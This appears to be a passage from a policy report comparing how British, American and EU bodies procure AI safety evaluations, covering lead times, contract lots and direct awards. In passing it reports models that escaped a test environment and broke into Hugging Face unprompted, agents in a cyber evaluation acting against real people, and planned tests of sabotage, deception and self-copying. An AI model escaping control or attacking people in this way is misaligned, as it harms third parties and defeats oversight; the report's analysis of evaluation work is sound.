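Standard terms don't suit every supplier. In 2024 DSIT hired Rethink Priorities, which had an American address, to provide "capture the flag" tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The standard terms required £5 million of employers' liability insurance, but in the order form, *Private Capture the Flag Evaluations* (2024), DSIT accepted $2 million. It also added a break clause because "unforeseen delays in contracting" had pushed some of the work towards the next financial year.

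Bids closed on 22 August 2024, and DSIT (2025) dates the £545,000 award to 3 December, 103 days later. The official start date was also 3 December, although the parties signed the order form on 12 December.

DSIT can move much faster than this. It chose RAND Europe 14 days after bids closed in December 2025, and work started on 5 January (DSIT, 2026). Its quickest award in this group came 12 days after the deadline and was also one of the largest. It hired Smarter Society, a small company, for £2.3 million to manage a fund for outside evaluations (DSIT, 2025). So the size of the contract doesn't explain the differences in speed.

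DSIT took 30 days after bids closed to award its safeguards survey to Faculty, a British AI company. Safeguards are the defences that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. According to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), UK AISI wanted a partner to map the defences of selected closed-source systems and the ways an attacker might get around them. Bids were due on 16 September 2024, and DSIT awarded the £298,630 contract on 16 October (DSIT, 2024). Work didn't start until 11 November, 56 days after the deadline, and the contract ended on 31 March 2025. An eight-week wait is tolerable for a survey of systems already in public use, but a red team with a 30-day window to attack an unreleased model would have run out of time before work began.

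The table compares five call-offs with an open tender that DSIT ran in the same period. DSIT doesn't say when it invited bids for the call-offs, so the lead times in the table start at the bid deadline, and the true lead times are longer.

| Work for UK AISI | Supplier | Bids due | Award | Days between | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a fund for outside evaluations | Smarter Society | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024 | 12 | £2.3 million |
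| Monitoring AI risks in infrastructure | RAND Europe | 5 December 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 14 | £348,959 |
| Safeguards survey | Faculty | 16 September 2024 | 16 October 2024 | 30 | £298,630 |
| Strategic business partner | Capgemini | 12 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 37 | £1.875 million |
| Capture-the-flag tests | Rethink Priorities | 22 August 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 103 | £545,000 |
| Chemical and biological evaluations (open tender) | Deloitte | 13 September 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 150 | £950,000 |

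DSIT advertised the open tender on 13 August 2024 in *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024). The supplier would help calibrate automated graders, support uplift studies and test whether models comply with harmful requests. Three firms bid, and Deloitte won, according to DSIT's *LLM Benchmarking (Chem)*. DSIT awarded the contract on 10 February 2025, 181 days after the notice.

RM6200 makes a fast purchase possible, but the supplier list doesn't explain the whole difference. Only 31 of the 181 days came before the bid deadline, and a call-off would also have needed a bidding period, though perhaps a shorter one. The other 150 days went on scoring, approval and signature. A call-off needs those steps too, and in the capture-the-flag order they took more than three months even with a list.

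The table leaves out the £5 million contract of July 2025 with Rethink Priorities UK, described earlier, because DSIT has not published the bid deadline. The contract is for "high quality research and evaluations" without listing particular tests, so DSIT seems to have been choosing a long-term partner. The supplier's American namesake had been building cyber tests for UK AISI since the previous December, which probably helped the bid, though the notice doesn't include the bidders' scores.

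DSIT also published awards late, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how fast UK AISI buys and for new firms to learn what it buys. It published the capture-the-flag award on 2 October 2025, ten months after making it and two days after the contract's end date. Smarter Society's award took almost a year to appear.

### One supplier and many small jobs

A buyer can avoid a competition for each job by choosing one supplier and then giving it a series of statements of work, short documents that define a task, its deadline and its price. UK AISI did this in April 2024, when DSIT hired the consultancy Capgemini for up to £3.6 million before tax through G-Cloud, a government framework for cloud services. DSIT's *Generative AI Delivery Partner* (2024) required Capgemini to give the institute access to its own and outside AI specialists. Each statement of work set the services, charges and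 any subcontractors for one job.

This arrangement moves part of the purchasing into the private sector. If UK AISI needs a virologist for three weeks, Capgemini can find and hire one without running a public competition. But this puts an extra company between the institute and the expert, and leaves the institute with fewer rival prices to compare. Under this contract the institute also generally paid for time and materials, so it carried much of the risk that a job would take longer than planned.

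In December 2024 DSIT chose Capgemini again, this time as a "strategic business partner" that would help to bring in more evaluation developers "with an emphasis on flexibility and pace" (DSIT, 2025). For its *AISI Analysis Call-off Contract (Full Service)*, DSIT wanted a supplier that already knew the institute's work and could take on research as needs emerged. A team that knows the institute's tools and security rules can start sooner than a newcomer, and this advantage grows with each job.

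Sometimes the work is so standard that an order needs almost no description. Under a £150,000 contract with DSIT, Arcanum Information Security tests up to 20 of UK AISI's own applications a year for security weaknesses, on request. All the tests follow CHECK, an existing government standard, according to DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024). Fourteen firms bid for the contract. No comparable standard exists for testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen, so scientists still have to decide what to measure for each order.

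### NIST's search for a model host

In 2026 CAISI needed a company to run open-weight models for it. Running a large model requires expensive processors, and a faulty setup can make the model perform worse than it is capable of. On 24 February NIST published a request for information, partly to decide whether to reserve a later competition for small businesses, as Hansen reported for the trade publication MeriTalk.

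NIST wanted the host to support each new model within "the first few business days" of its release. The host also had to scale up quickly without making CAISI reserve all the capacity in advance, check that it was serving models correctly, and keep none of the data. The first version listed seven requirements. On 10 March, the day responses were due, NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) replaced these with ten and extended the deadline to 16 March.

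CAISI now also wanted to send text to a model without the usual chat formatting, and to use the processors directly for any job it chose. It wanted security controls for sensitive government information, with all equipment and data inside the United States. A company that only sells access to popular models might have met most of the first list. Far fewer companies could meet all ten items, and several of the additions would probably have been hard to negotiate after an award.

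NIST planned to request quotations by the end of March and make an award by the end of June. Hiring a host would therefore have taken up to 126 days from the first notice on 24 February, and the host would then have had to react within a few days. The plan was reasonable, because the 126 days would go to setting up the agreement, and the few-day limit would apply to orders placed under it.

No request for quotations or award under that title has appeared since. NIST may have dropped the purchase, or it may have ordered hosting under an existing government-wide contract, which would have attracted less notice. It had asked companies to list any such contracts they held. The center has evaluated open-weight models, so it has some way to run them, but it is unclear whether it ever got the fast service it described.

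### Where standing agreements fail

A ceiling that looks generous at award can run out quickly. DSIT once paid £210,281 for a short laboratory study of whether non-experts could do a biology task with help from a language model, an internet search or a human expert. It bought the study through RM6126, a separate list for research services. Around ten studies of that size would use up NIST's $3 million. Raising a ceiling takes time, and under an indefinite-delivery contract it also gives competitors grounds to protest. DSIT appears to leave itself more room, since it published a value of up to £900,000 for the Faculty survey, three times the award.

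The choice of suppliers can also go out of date. NIST picked its five in August 2025, and the agreements could last until August 2030. A company founded in 2027 with the best test of AI agents in automated laboratories would not be among them. NIST could buy from it separately, but without the benefit of the agreement. An existing supplier, meanwhile, may have won its place by writing good exam questions when the center needed them, but have nobody who can build a simulated laboratory for an agent.

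A dynamic purchasing system solves the first problem because newcomers can join at any time. But RM6200 serves the whole public sector, and its categories fit evaluation badly. DSIT's infrastructure study was labelled "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots" and "Blue Light", the British term for emergency services. A broad list increases competition by bringing in more bidders, but DSIT has to read all their bids. One cyber contract drew eighteen proposals, which is a lot of reading for the few experts who also run the tests.

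On 15 January 2025, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) proposed a three-year, £19.5 million framework for UK AISI, solely for advanced AI research. It would have covered subjects including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, red-teaming, persuasion and autonomous systems, and suppliers would have had to meet common security requirements before joining. DSIT expected to open the competition on 1 May 2025. There is no public sign that it did, and in December 2025 it was still using RM6200. That is a pity, because a specialist framework would have let the institute check suppliers' security and expertise once, before any model arrived for testing.

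Repeated competition is probably the most serious weakness for work that depends on an access window. Suppose UK AISI receives a model for 30 days and wants an outside red-team from RM6200. Bidders need at least ten days to bid. If DSIT then matches its fastest award, 12 days, the red-team has eight days left. If the award takes 30 days after that bidding period, the median of the five call-offs above, the window closes before DSIT has chosen a supplier. The institute can run the competition before the model arrives, but it would have to describe the job without knowing what the model can do. It can also order from a single partner under a statement of work, if that partner has the right specialists free that month.

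## The European Commission's open tender in six lots

The European Commission chose a supplier for each type of risk to keep for about three years, so that it would not need a new competition for every job. It used a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), which it divided into six parts, called lots, each with its own budget and winner. An organisation that knows only about cyberattacks can therefore bid for only the cyber lot.

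The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, bases the purchase on three articles of the law of that name. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether developers comply, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate models, and Article 93 lets it seek corrective measures, which can include restricting a model's availability. A developer that has to pull a model from the European market will probably challenge the tests behind that decision in court, so the Office needs tests that can withstand scrutiny from hostile experts.

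### The lots and their shared tasks

The Commission valued the whole tender at €9.08 million in its advance notice. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by a consultant who helps organisations bid for EU contracts, breaks this down by lot.

| Lot | The danger or the product | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | A model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
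| 2. Cyber offence | A model finds security holes or carries out attacks | €2 million |
| 3. Loss of control | A model deceives people or escapes their control | €1.8 million |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | A model persuades or tricks people into harmful acts | €1.2 million |
| 5. Sociotechnical risk | Wider harms such as discrimination or threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

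The first five lots share a list of tasks. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm could occur. For a biological weapon, they might list the steps an attacker must complete, decide which a model could make easier, and set a threshold, such as a novice completing a laboratory step that normally takes a trained biologist.

The contractor then writes new tests that stay private to the Commission and adapts existing public tests to the same framework, which costs less than writing every test from scratch. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template so that the Office can compare results across models.

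The Commission buys red-teaming and uplift studies on demand because they can't be done until there is a model to test. The last task is a regular briefing on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways to get more capability out of a model.

Lot 6 covers software, support for cloud computing, and a method for running complex agent tests. Buying this once makes sense because five contractors with five systems would leave the Office to maintain all of them. But the other lots probably depend on it, so if the software is late, the cyber contractor may have good agent tests but no system to run them on.

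### From the advance notice to the first meeting

The Commission used an open procedure under the Financial Regulation, the rulebook for spending the EU's budget, so any eligible organisation could bid without an invitation.

The advance notice came out on 28 April 2025. DevelopmentAid's *European Commission Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, a list of that department's tenders, showed it as a forecast that day. An advance notice alerts suppliers to a planned tender but doesn't oblige the Commission to go ahead. It mainly helps small organisations, which need time to find partners.

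The call followed 73 days later, on 10 July, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (licitatia.ro, 2025), a Romanian tender listing. By then the estimate had risen to €9.33 million. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) reported that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and that bids were due on 25 August. The Commission was fairly generous in giving bidders 46 days, since the rules normally require about a month, although the period fell during the European summer holidays.

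After the deadline, an EU body judges the bids against three sets of criteria. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, explains them in its guide for bidders. Exclusion criteria rule out bidders that are, for example, bankrupt or guilty of fraud. Selection criteria test whether a bidder has the legal standing, money and experience to do the job. The body then uses award criteria to compare the remaining offers, usually on quality and price. If the Commission sends the result electronically, the standstill before it signs the contract lasts at least ten days. A losing bidder can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

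| Event | Date | Days since the advance notice |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 28 April 2025 | 0 |
| Call for tenders | 10 July 2025 | 73 |
| Bids due | 25 August 2025 | 119 |
| First meeting on the sociotechnical lot | January 2026 | 248 to 278 |
| First winner announced (CBRN lot) | 2 February 2026 | 280 |
| Enforcement powers begin | 2 August 2026 | 461 |

The winners' announcements omit the signature date, the final price and the number of bids, which an official award notice would normally give. The exact lead time therefore can't be calculated. But if the Commission signed the sociotechnical contract before the January meeting, as buyers normally do, the award came at most 278 days after the advance notice of 28 April 2025 and at most 159 days after the bid deadline.

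Five months from bid deadline to award is ordinary for this kind of purchase. In a tender for IT services worth €8.075 million, bidders had until 19 November 2025 and the buyer made the award 156 days later, on 24 April 2026, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *European Data Portal* (2025). DSIT's open tender for chemical and biological evaluations took 150 days over the same stage. Each of the Commission's six lots needed its own comparison of offers, but this doesn't seem to have added much time.

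### The known winners

FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety and red-teams models, leads the CBRN lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists two partners. SecureBio, which already had an agreement with the US center, covers biological threats, and SaferAI covers risk modelling and governance. Three subcontractors supply narrower expertise: GovAI in threat modelling, Nemesys Insights in CBRN weapons, and Equistamp in engineering evaluations.

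SecureBio (2026) says that for its share of the work it will bring in tests it has already made, including its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. It will also write new tests to fill gaps, compare models' scores with those of human experts, and build the systems that run the biological tests. The existing tests need little new writing, so the Commission should have something usable early in the contract.

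The sociotechnical lot went to a very different kind of bidder, the policy consultancy Technopolis Group. It had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Technopolis Group's partners include the large Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), the team will also design a technical toolkit for checking compliance, and the work runs to the end of 2028.

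The leaders of the other four lots are harder to identify. FAR.AI also does red-teaming on the manipulation lot as a subcontractor, so at least one group works on two lots. This overlap could matter when a developer releases a major model, because the Office may want weapons and manipulation tests in the same month, and both orders would go partly to the same people.

### How small nonprofits met the entry conditions

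A nonprofit with a dozen staff can know more about testing models for biological risks than a large consultancy and still fail the selection criteria. A joint bid helps because the Commission can normally combine the members' resources. Suppose a lot requires a yearly income of €1 million and two similar earlier projects. A nonprofit with €700,000 and one project fails both requirements, but it can meet them by bidding with a partner that has €500,000 and one project.

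The members of such a group usually share liability for the whole contract, so a small nonprofit may have to answer for its partner's failure. A subcontractor avoids most of that risk because it signs with the contractor instead of the Commission, and the contractor remains responsible for the subcontractor's work. But a subcontractor has less say over the project and depends on the contractor to send it work.

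The consultant's rule of thumb in the post on the tender is that an organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner, one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and one with more than 50 and a three-year history should bid alone. Every bidder needs at least one substantial earlier project. The consultant had seen many small startups fail because they didn't understand how public tenders work, and complained that AI contracts worth millions routinely went to the same consultancies, which knew the paperwork "inside out" but knew little about AI. Consultants who sell help with bids have a reason to make bidding sound hard, though this one offered the help free.

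The two known results only partly support the complaint. Technopolis is an experienced consultancy, although it brought in technical partners. The CBRN lot went to the sort of specialist nonprofits that the post was urging to apply. The Commission also gave work to organisations from outside Europe. A reply under the post, based on a chatbot's summary of the tender, suggested that organisations from ineligible countries could still take part as subcontractors. Two American organisations took larger roles, FAR.AI as a leader and SecureBio as a full partner.

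The burden is also heavy because a consortium has to split the money among its members. If the price of the CBRN lot was close to the estimate, the lot pays about €600,000 a year. Shared among six organisations, that averages €100,000 each, perhaps enough for one specialist. Weeks of bid-writing in August are a lot of work for a small nonprofit to put in for one salary, and the bid may lose.

### Ordering a test under the contract

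When the AI Office wants a red-team for the CBRN lot, it already has a contractor, so it doesn't need to invite rival bids. This removes the repeated competition that makes the British supplier list too slow for a 30-day access window. It also spreads the setup time across orders. The Commission took 207 days to get from the call on 10 July 2025 to the first public winner on 2 February 2026. If the Office orders work on 20 models during the contract, that comes to about ten days per model, whereas a separate tender for each model would take most of a year.

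Outsiders cannot judge how quickly a contractor must respond to an order, because the Commission's summary of the tasks describes the services as "ad hoc and on demand" but gives no deadline. The deadline matters because a contractor that must start within five days is a great help, while one that may take six weeks to assemble a team is not much better than a new call-off.

Some contractors may also need to be appointed under Article 92 of the Act, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A contractor who writes questions for the Office's own staff to run probably doesn't need such an appointment, but one who red-teams a model that the Commission obtained by using its legal powers is much closer to being such an expert. The Act requires those experts to be independent of developers. The Commission would be wise to decide which contractors need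 an appointment before it needs one urgently.

Independence is hard to ensure because few groups can test the most advanced models, and developers hire them too. A group that red-teams a model for the Commission this year may want its developer as a client next year. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the Commission was still inviting experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified an evaluator should be when a developer hires it. The same page mentions a Network of Evaluators, whose members agreed to join at workshops in December 2024 and April 2025. The Office can contact these members, but membership is not a contract, and the Office can't order a test from the network.

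The budget limits the on-demand work more than any procedure does. DSIT paid roughly €240,000 for its short laboratory study. At that price, one uplift study a year would use about two-fifths of the CBRN lot's annual budget, which must also cover the workshops, private tests and briefings. The Office can afford only an occasional uplift study and will have to choose the models for it carefully.

### Tasks fixed in 2025 for models of 2028

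The Commission announced the six lots in April 2025, while the code of practice was still a draft. The code missed its 2 May deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The final version was published on 10 July, the same day as the call for tenders. Bidders had to price work running to the end of 2028 without knowing what the models they would evaluate would be like.

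The lots already overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident falls under cyber offence, because the models attacked a company, and equally under loss of control, because nobody had told them to. These are separate lots with separate budgets. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, 高 reported. The contractors' briefings are meant to cover incidents, but a contractor without inside access to a developer will often hear of one no sooner than the public does.

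The tasks are worded broadly enough for the Office to adapt to some new risks. A contract for "red-teaming" can cover a kind of attack that nobody had thought of in 2025, and a workshop in 2027 can set new thresholds. But the Office can't easily shift €1 million from manipulation to cyber offence if cyber offence becomes the more pressing risk, because EU rules allow only limited changes to a signed contract and normally require a new procedure for a large increase.

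### Ready for the enforcement powers?

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as planned. But EU lawmakers delayed other parts of the Act in a package called the AI Omnibus, moving the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, Xinhua reported.

The CBRN consortium therefore had 181 days between its announcement and the first day of the new powers, and the sociotechnical team had six to seven months. That was enough time to hold workshops, adapt existing tests and write some private ones. The timing also helped, because the contractors could practise on models already on sale while the Office waited for the right to demand others. A delay like the one in NIST's chemical and biological competition, where the bid deadline slipped by 39 days, would have been a setback but wouldn't have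 left the Office without help in August.

The Office also had more than 140 staff of its own in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a reply by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Outside help is therefore probably most useful in biology and chemistry, where a cybersecurity background is of little use.

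The Commission's powers will continue indefinitely after work under the present contracts ends in December 2028. If the next tender takes as long as this one, the Commission will have to publish its advance notice by late March 2028 to have new contractors in place on time. By then, it will have to decide which risks deserve their own lots in 2031.

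## Awards to a single supplier without competition

The European Commission took about nine months to choose suppliers for its six lots. An institute that already knows which supplier it wants can save much of that time by giving that supplier a contract without competition. This is called a direct award in the United Kingdom and a sole-source award in the United States. Both countries allow it only as an exception, and the buyer usually has to justify it in writing.

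### The American grounds

Part 6 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten purchasing rules that federal agencies now follow, gives seven grounds for limiting competition. The one that best fits evaluation work applies when only one responsible source can supply what the agency needs and no other product or service would meet the need. Suppose a nonprofit has spent three years timing professional hackers on 80 unpublished tasks. CAISI could use this ground to buy those timings, because only the nonprofit has them, but not to buy a good hacking test that several firms could build.

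An agency can also award a contract without competition to a researcher who sends it an unsolicited proposal, provided the idea is unique and innovative and the government can't get its substance elsewhere. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, but not NIST, have a wider version of this rule that covers a source with a "unique capability" to do the research it proposes.

Urgency is the other obvious ground. The agency must show that the government would suffer serious injury, financial or otherwise, if it had to approach more suppliers. The contract can normally last no longer than a year, and the contracting officer may write the justification after the award if writing it first would cause an unreasonable delay. These terms would suit a 30-day access window, but an agency may not claim urgency that results from its own lack of planning. CAISI knows that new models will keep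 coming, so the arrival of one is hardly unusual. It would have a much better case if a model unexpectedly gave its testers working advice on a nerve agent.

In the justification, the contracting officer describes the market research, explains why the price is fair, and lists any steps the agency may take to allow competition next time. Contracting officers can approve their own justifications up to $900,000. Above that, and up to $20 million, they need approval from the agency's advocate for competition. The agency publishes the justification within 14 days of the award, or 30 days for an urgent one. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a June 2026 proposal that would let contracting officers at the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard approve awards of up to $10 million. Other civilian agencies, such as NIST, would keep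 the $900,000 limit.

Small purchases are much easier. The general limit for them has been $350,000 since 1 October 2025. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, an agency buying a commercial service below that limit only has to record that just one source is available and why it thinks so. Schwabe's *Part 13* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy of the new rules, shows a similar test for services that nobody sells commercially, which is that only one source is "reasonably available". SecureBio's October 2025 order, at $331,800, would have fitted under the limit. Staff can use a government payment card for most purchases up to $15,000 (the figure in the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*), which would cover a few days of a chemist's advice. But NIST can't split a large job into small ones to qualify for these easier rules.

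### The UK institute's first direct awards

Britain's older rules still governed the institute's first awards. Regulation 32 of the 2015 regulations, *Use of the negotiated procedure without prior publication*, allowed a direct award when "competition is absent for technical reasons" and only one supplier could do the work. The buyer also had to show that no reasonable alternative existed and that it had not ruled out competition itself by writing the specification too narrowly. A department that demanded a red team with experience of one developer's last three models, for example, might have failed that last condition. These rules applied only to contracts above a value threshold.

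On 5 September 2023, DSIT used Regulation 32 to give Faculty, which later won the safeguards survey, a £487,325 contract to do research for the Frontier AI Taskforce. This government team became the institute that November. DSIT's award notice, *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), attributes the choice to "a unique capability Faculty have" but doesn't name the capability, so an outsider can't check whether there was a reasonable alternative. DSIT published the notice 29 days after concluding the contract, too late for a rival to offer an alternative.

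The new institute obtained evaluation work through two direct awards in early 2024. On 15 January, DSIT hired Pattern Labs, a company with a Delaware address, for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice (DSIT, 2024). Work started 17 days later, on 1 February. DSIT first valued the contract at £195,434, then changed the end date to 25 April and raised the value to £293,151.

On 30 January, DSIT (2024) hired Turing Innovations, the trading company of the Alan Turing Institute, for red-teaming with human experts. Work began only ten days later, on 9 February. The contract's value rose from £107,166.82 to £160,750.23.

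Both contracts grew by 50%, the second to the penny. Under Regulation 72 of *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, a buyer could add necessary extra work, or respond to events it could not have foreseen, without a new competition as long as the price rose by no more than 50%. DSIT didn't cite that rule in either notice, but two increases at the limit suggest that it worked out the most it could add and then fitted the extra work to that amount.

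DSIT published two notices for the Turing Innovations contract, and they give different dates. The first gives the award date as 30 January 2024. The second, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, gives the contract date as 12 March, 42 days later. The original price was too low for Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts. A price increase took the contract over the threshold, so DSIT published the second notice there with the higher price. The March date is therefore probably when the two sides agreed the increase, although DSIT labelled it as if the contract were new. The dates 30 January and 9 February are better for measuring how quickly the red-teaming began.

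DSIT cited Regulation 32 only in the second notice, since the full rules did not apply to the contract at its original price. It claimed there that only Turing Innovations could supply the service. That may well have been true by March, because the firm had been doing the work for a month. But DSIT had given the firm that advantage by hiring it without a competition.

Nobody outside DSIT can calculate a lead time for these three awards, because the department published nothing until the contracts were in place. All three look very fast, but the public record leaves out the weeks DSIT spent finding the suppliers and agreeing terms.

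### Notices before the award

The Procurement Act 2023 kept most of the old grounds, but it makes the buyer announce its choice before signing. The government's *Guidance* on direct awards, updated in March 2026, sets out three notices:

1. In a transparency notice, the buyer gives the legal ground, the reasons and normally the supplier's name.
2. In a contract award notice, it announces that it is about to sign. This usually starts a standstill of eight working days.
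3. In a contract details notice, it publishes the terms after signing.

The single-supplier ground for awarding a contract without competition has changed little. A separate ground, for prototypes, could suit a new kind of evaluation, since it lets a buyer pay one supplier to develop a first version and find out whether it works. It doesn't cover routine use of the evaluation afterwards.

Urgency removes the standstill, but it must be extreme, unforeseeable and not caused by the buyer. In August 2026, UK AISI needed better security quickly after agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. If it had wanted to hire outside help without a competition, it would have had trouble claiming urgency, because its own test had caused the emergency.

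In 2026, for example, DSIT awarded Avella Security a contract for security and programme support for UK AISI, not for evaluations. It published all three notices within 20 days, with the transparency notice on 16 June, the award notice on 22 June and the contract details on 6 July (DSIT, 2026). DSIT said the work needed "immediate continuity of delivery". If the usual standstill applied, it could not have signed the contract before 2 July.

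DSIT could have moved faster by publishing the first two notices together, which the guidance allows even while negotiations continue. It did so in January 2026 for a much larger contract, a direct award of £10.5 million over four years to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute (DSIT, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The money is for a center that will develop tests for AI, with a focus on highly capable systems. DSIT published the award notice 31 minutes after the transparency notice and signed the contract on 21 January, 14 days after announcing the plan (Find a Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). Its open tender for chemical and biological evaluations, worth less than a tenth as much, took 181 days from notice to award.

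Even if the government publishes both notices on the same day, the standstill lasts 10 to 12 calendar days, depending on weekends, which is at least a third of a 30-day access window. A contract below the threshold avoids the wait. On 2 October 2025 DSIT (2025) paid the nonprofit SaferAI £63,542.92 to review UK AISI's methods of assessing risk, and published the award the same day. The only justification in the notice, which is titled "Justification", is the phrase "absence of competition for technical reason".

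| Work | Supplier | Award or signature | First public notice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Faculty | 5 September 2023 | 29 days after | £487,325 |
| Cyber evaluation | Pattern Labs | 15 January 2024 | 25 days after | £195,434, later £293,151 |
| Red-teaming | Turing Innovations | 30 January 2024 | 16 days after | £107,167, later £160,750 |
| Review of risk methods | SaferAI | 2 October 2025 | Same day | £63,543 |
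| AI measurement center | National Physical Laboratory | 21 January 2026 | 14 days before | £10.5 million |
| Security support | Avella Security | By 6 July 2026 | Up to 20 days before | Unknown |

### How many groups can do the work?

A direct award is easy to defend if only one group can do the job. A model that is good at AI research could speed up the development of its successors, and the American center tried to find out who could test for that skill. On 5 March 2025, NIST (2025) asked for organizations that could build such tests, time human experts on the same tasks, or write scoring systems. The tests would also cover a model's ability to sabotage that research, deceive people, or copy itself out of its developer's control.

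Respondents needed technical staff with three to five years' experience in AI, which was a modest requirement. They also needed to have assessed the most advanced models before, which very few organizations had done by early 2025. NIST would not count experience of using AI for similar jobs or of assessing AI products for purchase, which is what an ordinary consultancy would probably have offered.

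NIST gave evaluators ten days to reply, ending on a Saturday, and warned that registering as a federal contractor could take several weeks. A small group that had never worked for the government could not have finished registering before the deadline, though it could have started in the hope of bidding later. Some capable evaluators may never have replied, so few replies would have been weak evidence that few capable evaluators exist.

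No award from this notice has become public. NIST had promised only market research, and it has not published the number of replies. Its purchase of chemical and biological evaluations did go ahead that August, with five suppliers.

In September 2025 the center sought suppliers again, this time with AI research as one of many subjects. NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) asked for firms that could each create test data, label it and translate it between any two of 19 languages, including Yoruba, Bengali and Swahili. This suits large data companies better than small teams of specialists, who may write excellent tests of AI research but would need a partner to translate them.

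British competitions suggest that fairly many suppliers will bid for cyber work and few for other kinds. DSIT's 2025 contract for cyber and autonomy evaluations drew 18 bids, while its two chemical and biological purchases drew four and three. In August 2025 only two companies bid for a £5 million contract to supply volunteers for UK AISI's studies of people using AI. Prolific, an online recruitment company, won the contract. DSIT wanted volunteers for about 20 uplift studies, each with an average of 200 people working for about four hours, or about 16,000 hours in total. It also wanted volunteers for 20 to 40 other studies, most of which would need about 1,000 people each.

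The 18 bidders weren't necessarily capable of the work, and DSIT hasn't published their scores. Perhaps most were general consultancies with little experience of advanced models. But if even three could have done the job, DSIT would have struggled to claim that only one supplier existed. That claim is more plausible for a narrow biological task, but the record shows a handful of suppliers for that work too, and the law requires that there be only one.

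### Is it worth skipping the competition?

The main attraction of a direct award is speed. The Turing Innovations team began work ten days after the award, whereas even a call-off as quick as DSIT's fastest would have kept it waiting at least 22 days. For a contract above the threshold, the new standstill removes about half of that advantage, so a direct award now saves perhaps ten days compared with DSIT's fastest competition. It saves far more compared with a slow one, such as the capture-the-flag order that took 103 days after bids closed.

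A direct award also spares the institute's experts from reading bids, which matters most for a job as small as SaferAI's review.

A supplier with no rivals can charge more. DSIT listed price as the only award criterion for both Faculty and Turing Innovations, but it had one offer in each case and so no other price to compare. Buyers can reduce this problem without a full competition. NIST asked the respondents to its March notice what they had charged for similar work, and the British guidance lets a buyer sound out several suppliers informally before a direct award. Neither method helps much with a test that nobody has built before, because it has no market price.

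Continuity is harder to judge, because the familiarity that lets an existing supplier start quickly also makes it more expensive to replace. DSIT's contracts with Avella may be an example. In October 2025 DSIT gave the company a three-month direct award of £98,736 to pass on its cyber security expertise to a permanent member of staff (DSIT, 2025). The award notice does not mention UK AISI. A later version of the notice, copied by the contract-tracking company Stotles, puts the value at £164,560, exactly five months at the original monthly rate. DSIT's June 2026 contract with Avella was again for "continued" support. If these contracts cover the same service, the handover took much longer than DSIT had planned.

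Direct awards can also keep new groups out. NIST wanted suppliers who had already assessed advanced models, and a direct award gives more of that experience to a group that already has it. Newcomers could prove themselves through small contracts, or through subcontracts like those in the Commission's CBRN lot, but only if someone chooses to give them the work.

There appears to be no public audit of whether the institutes' direct awards cost more, or produced worse tests, than their competitive ones. The wider British figures show how often buyers make direct awards and how well they explain them. Wisdom's *Procurement Act 2023* counts 1,954 transparency notices by 26 September 2025, about a fifth of advertised procurements. Most were for contracts under £1 million. Many buyers named the legal ground but gave no reasons, so rivals have little to base an objection on in the time allowed for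 one. DSIT broke the notice rule by publishing the transparency information for Avella's 2025 award after the award was made, which it blamed on an "administrative oversight".

Buyers can get some of this speed without giving up competition altogether. According to *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards*, British buyers can make direct awards for similar work for five years after a competed contract if they announced that intention in the original tender. Call-offs from a framework don't qualify. UK AISI could therefore advertise one red-teaming contract openly and then hire the winner again for each new model. It would normally still have to wait eight working days each time, which leaves 18 to 20 days of a 30-day window. It could avoid that wait by writing the later rounds into the first contract as options with fixed prices. CAISI could do the same, because American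 agencies can use such options without another competition if they evaluated the option prices in the first competition.

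## Joint research agreements, consortia and memoranda without payment

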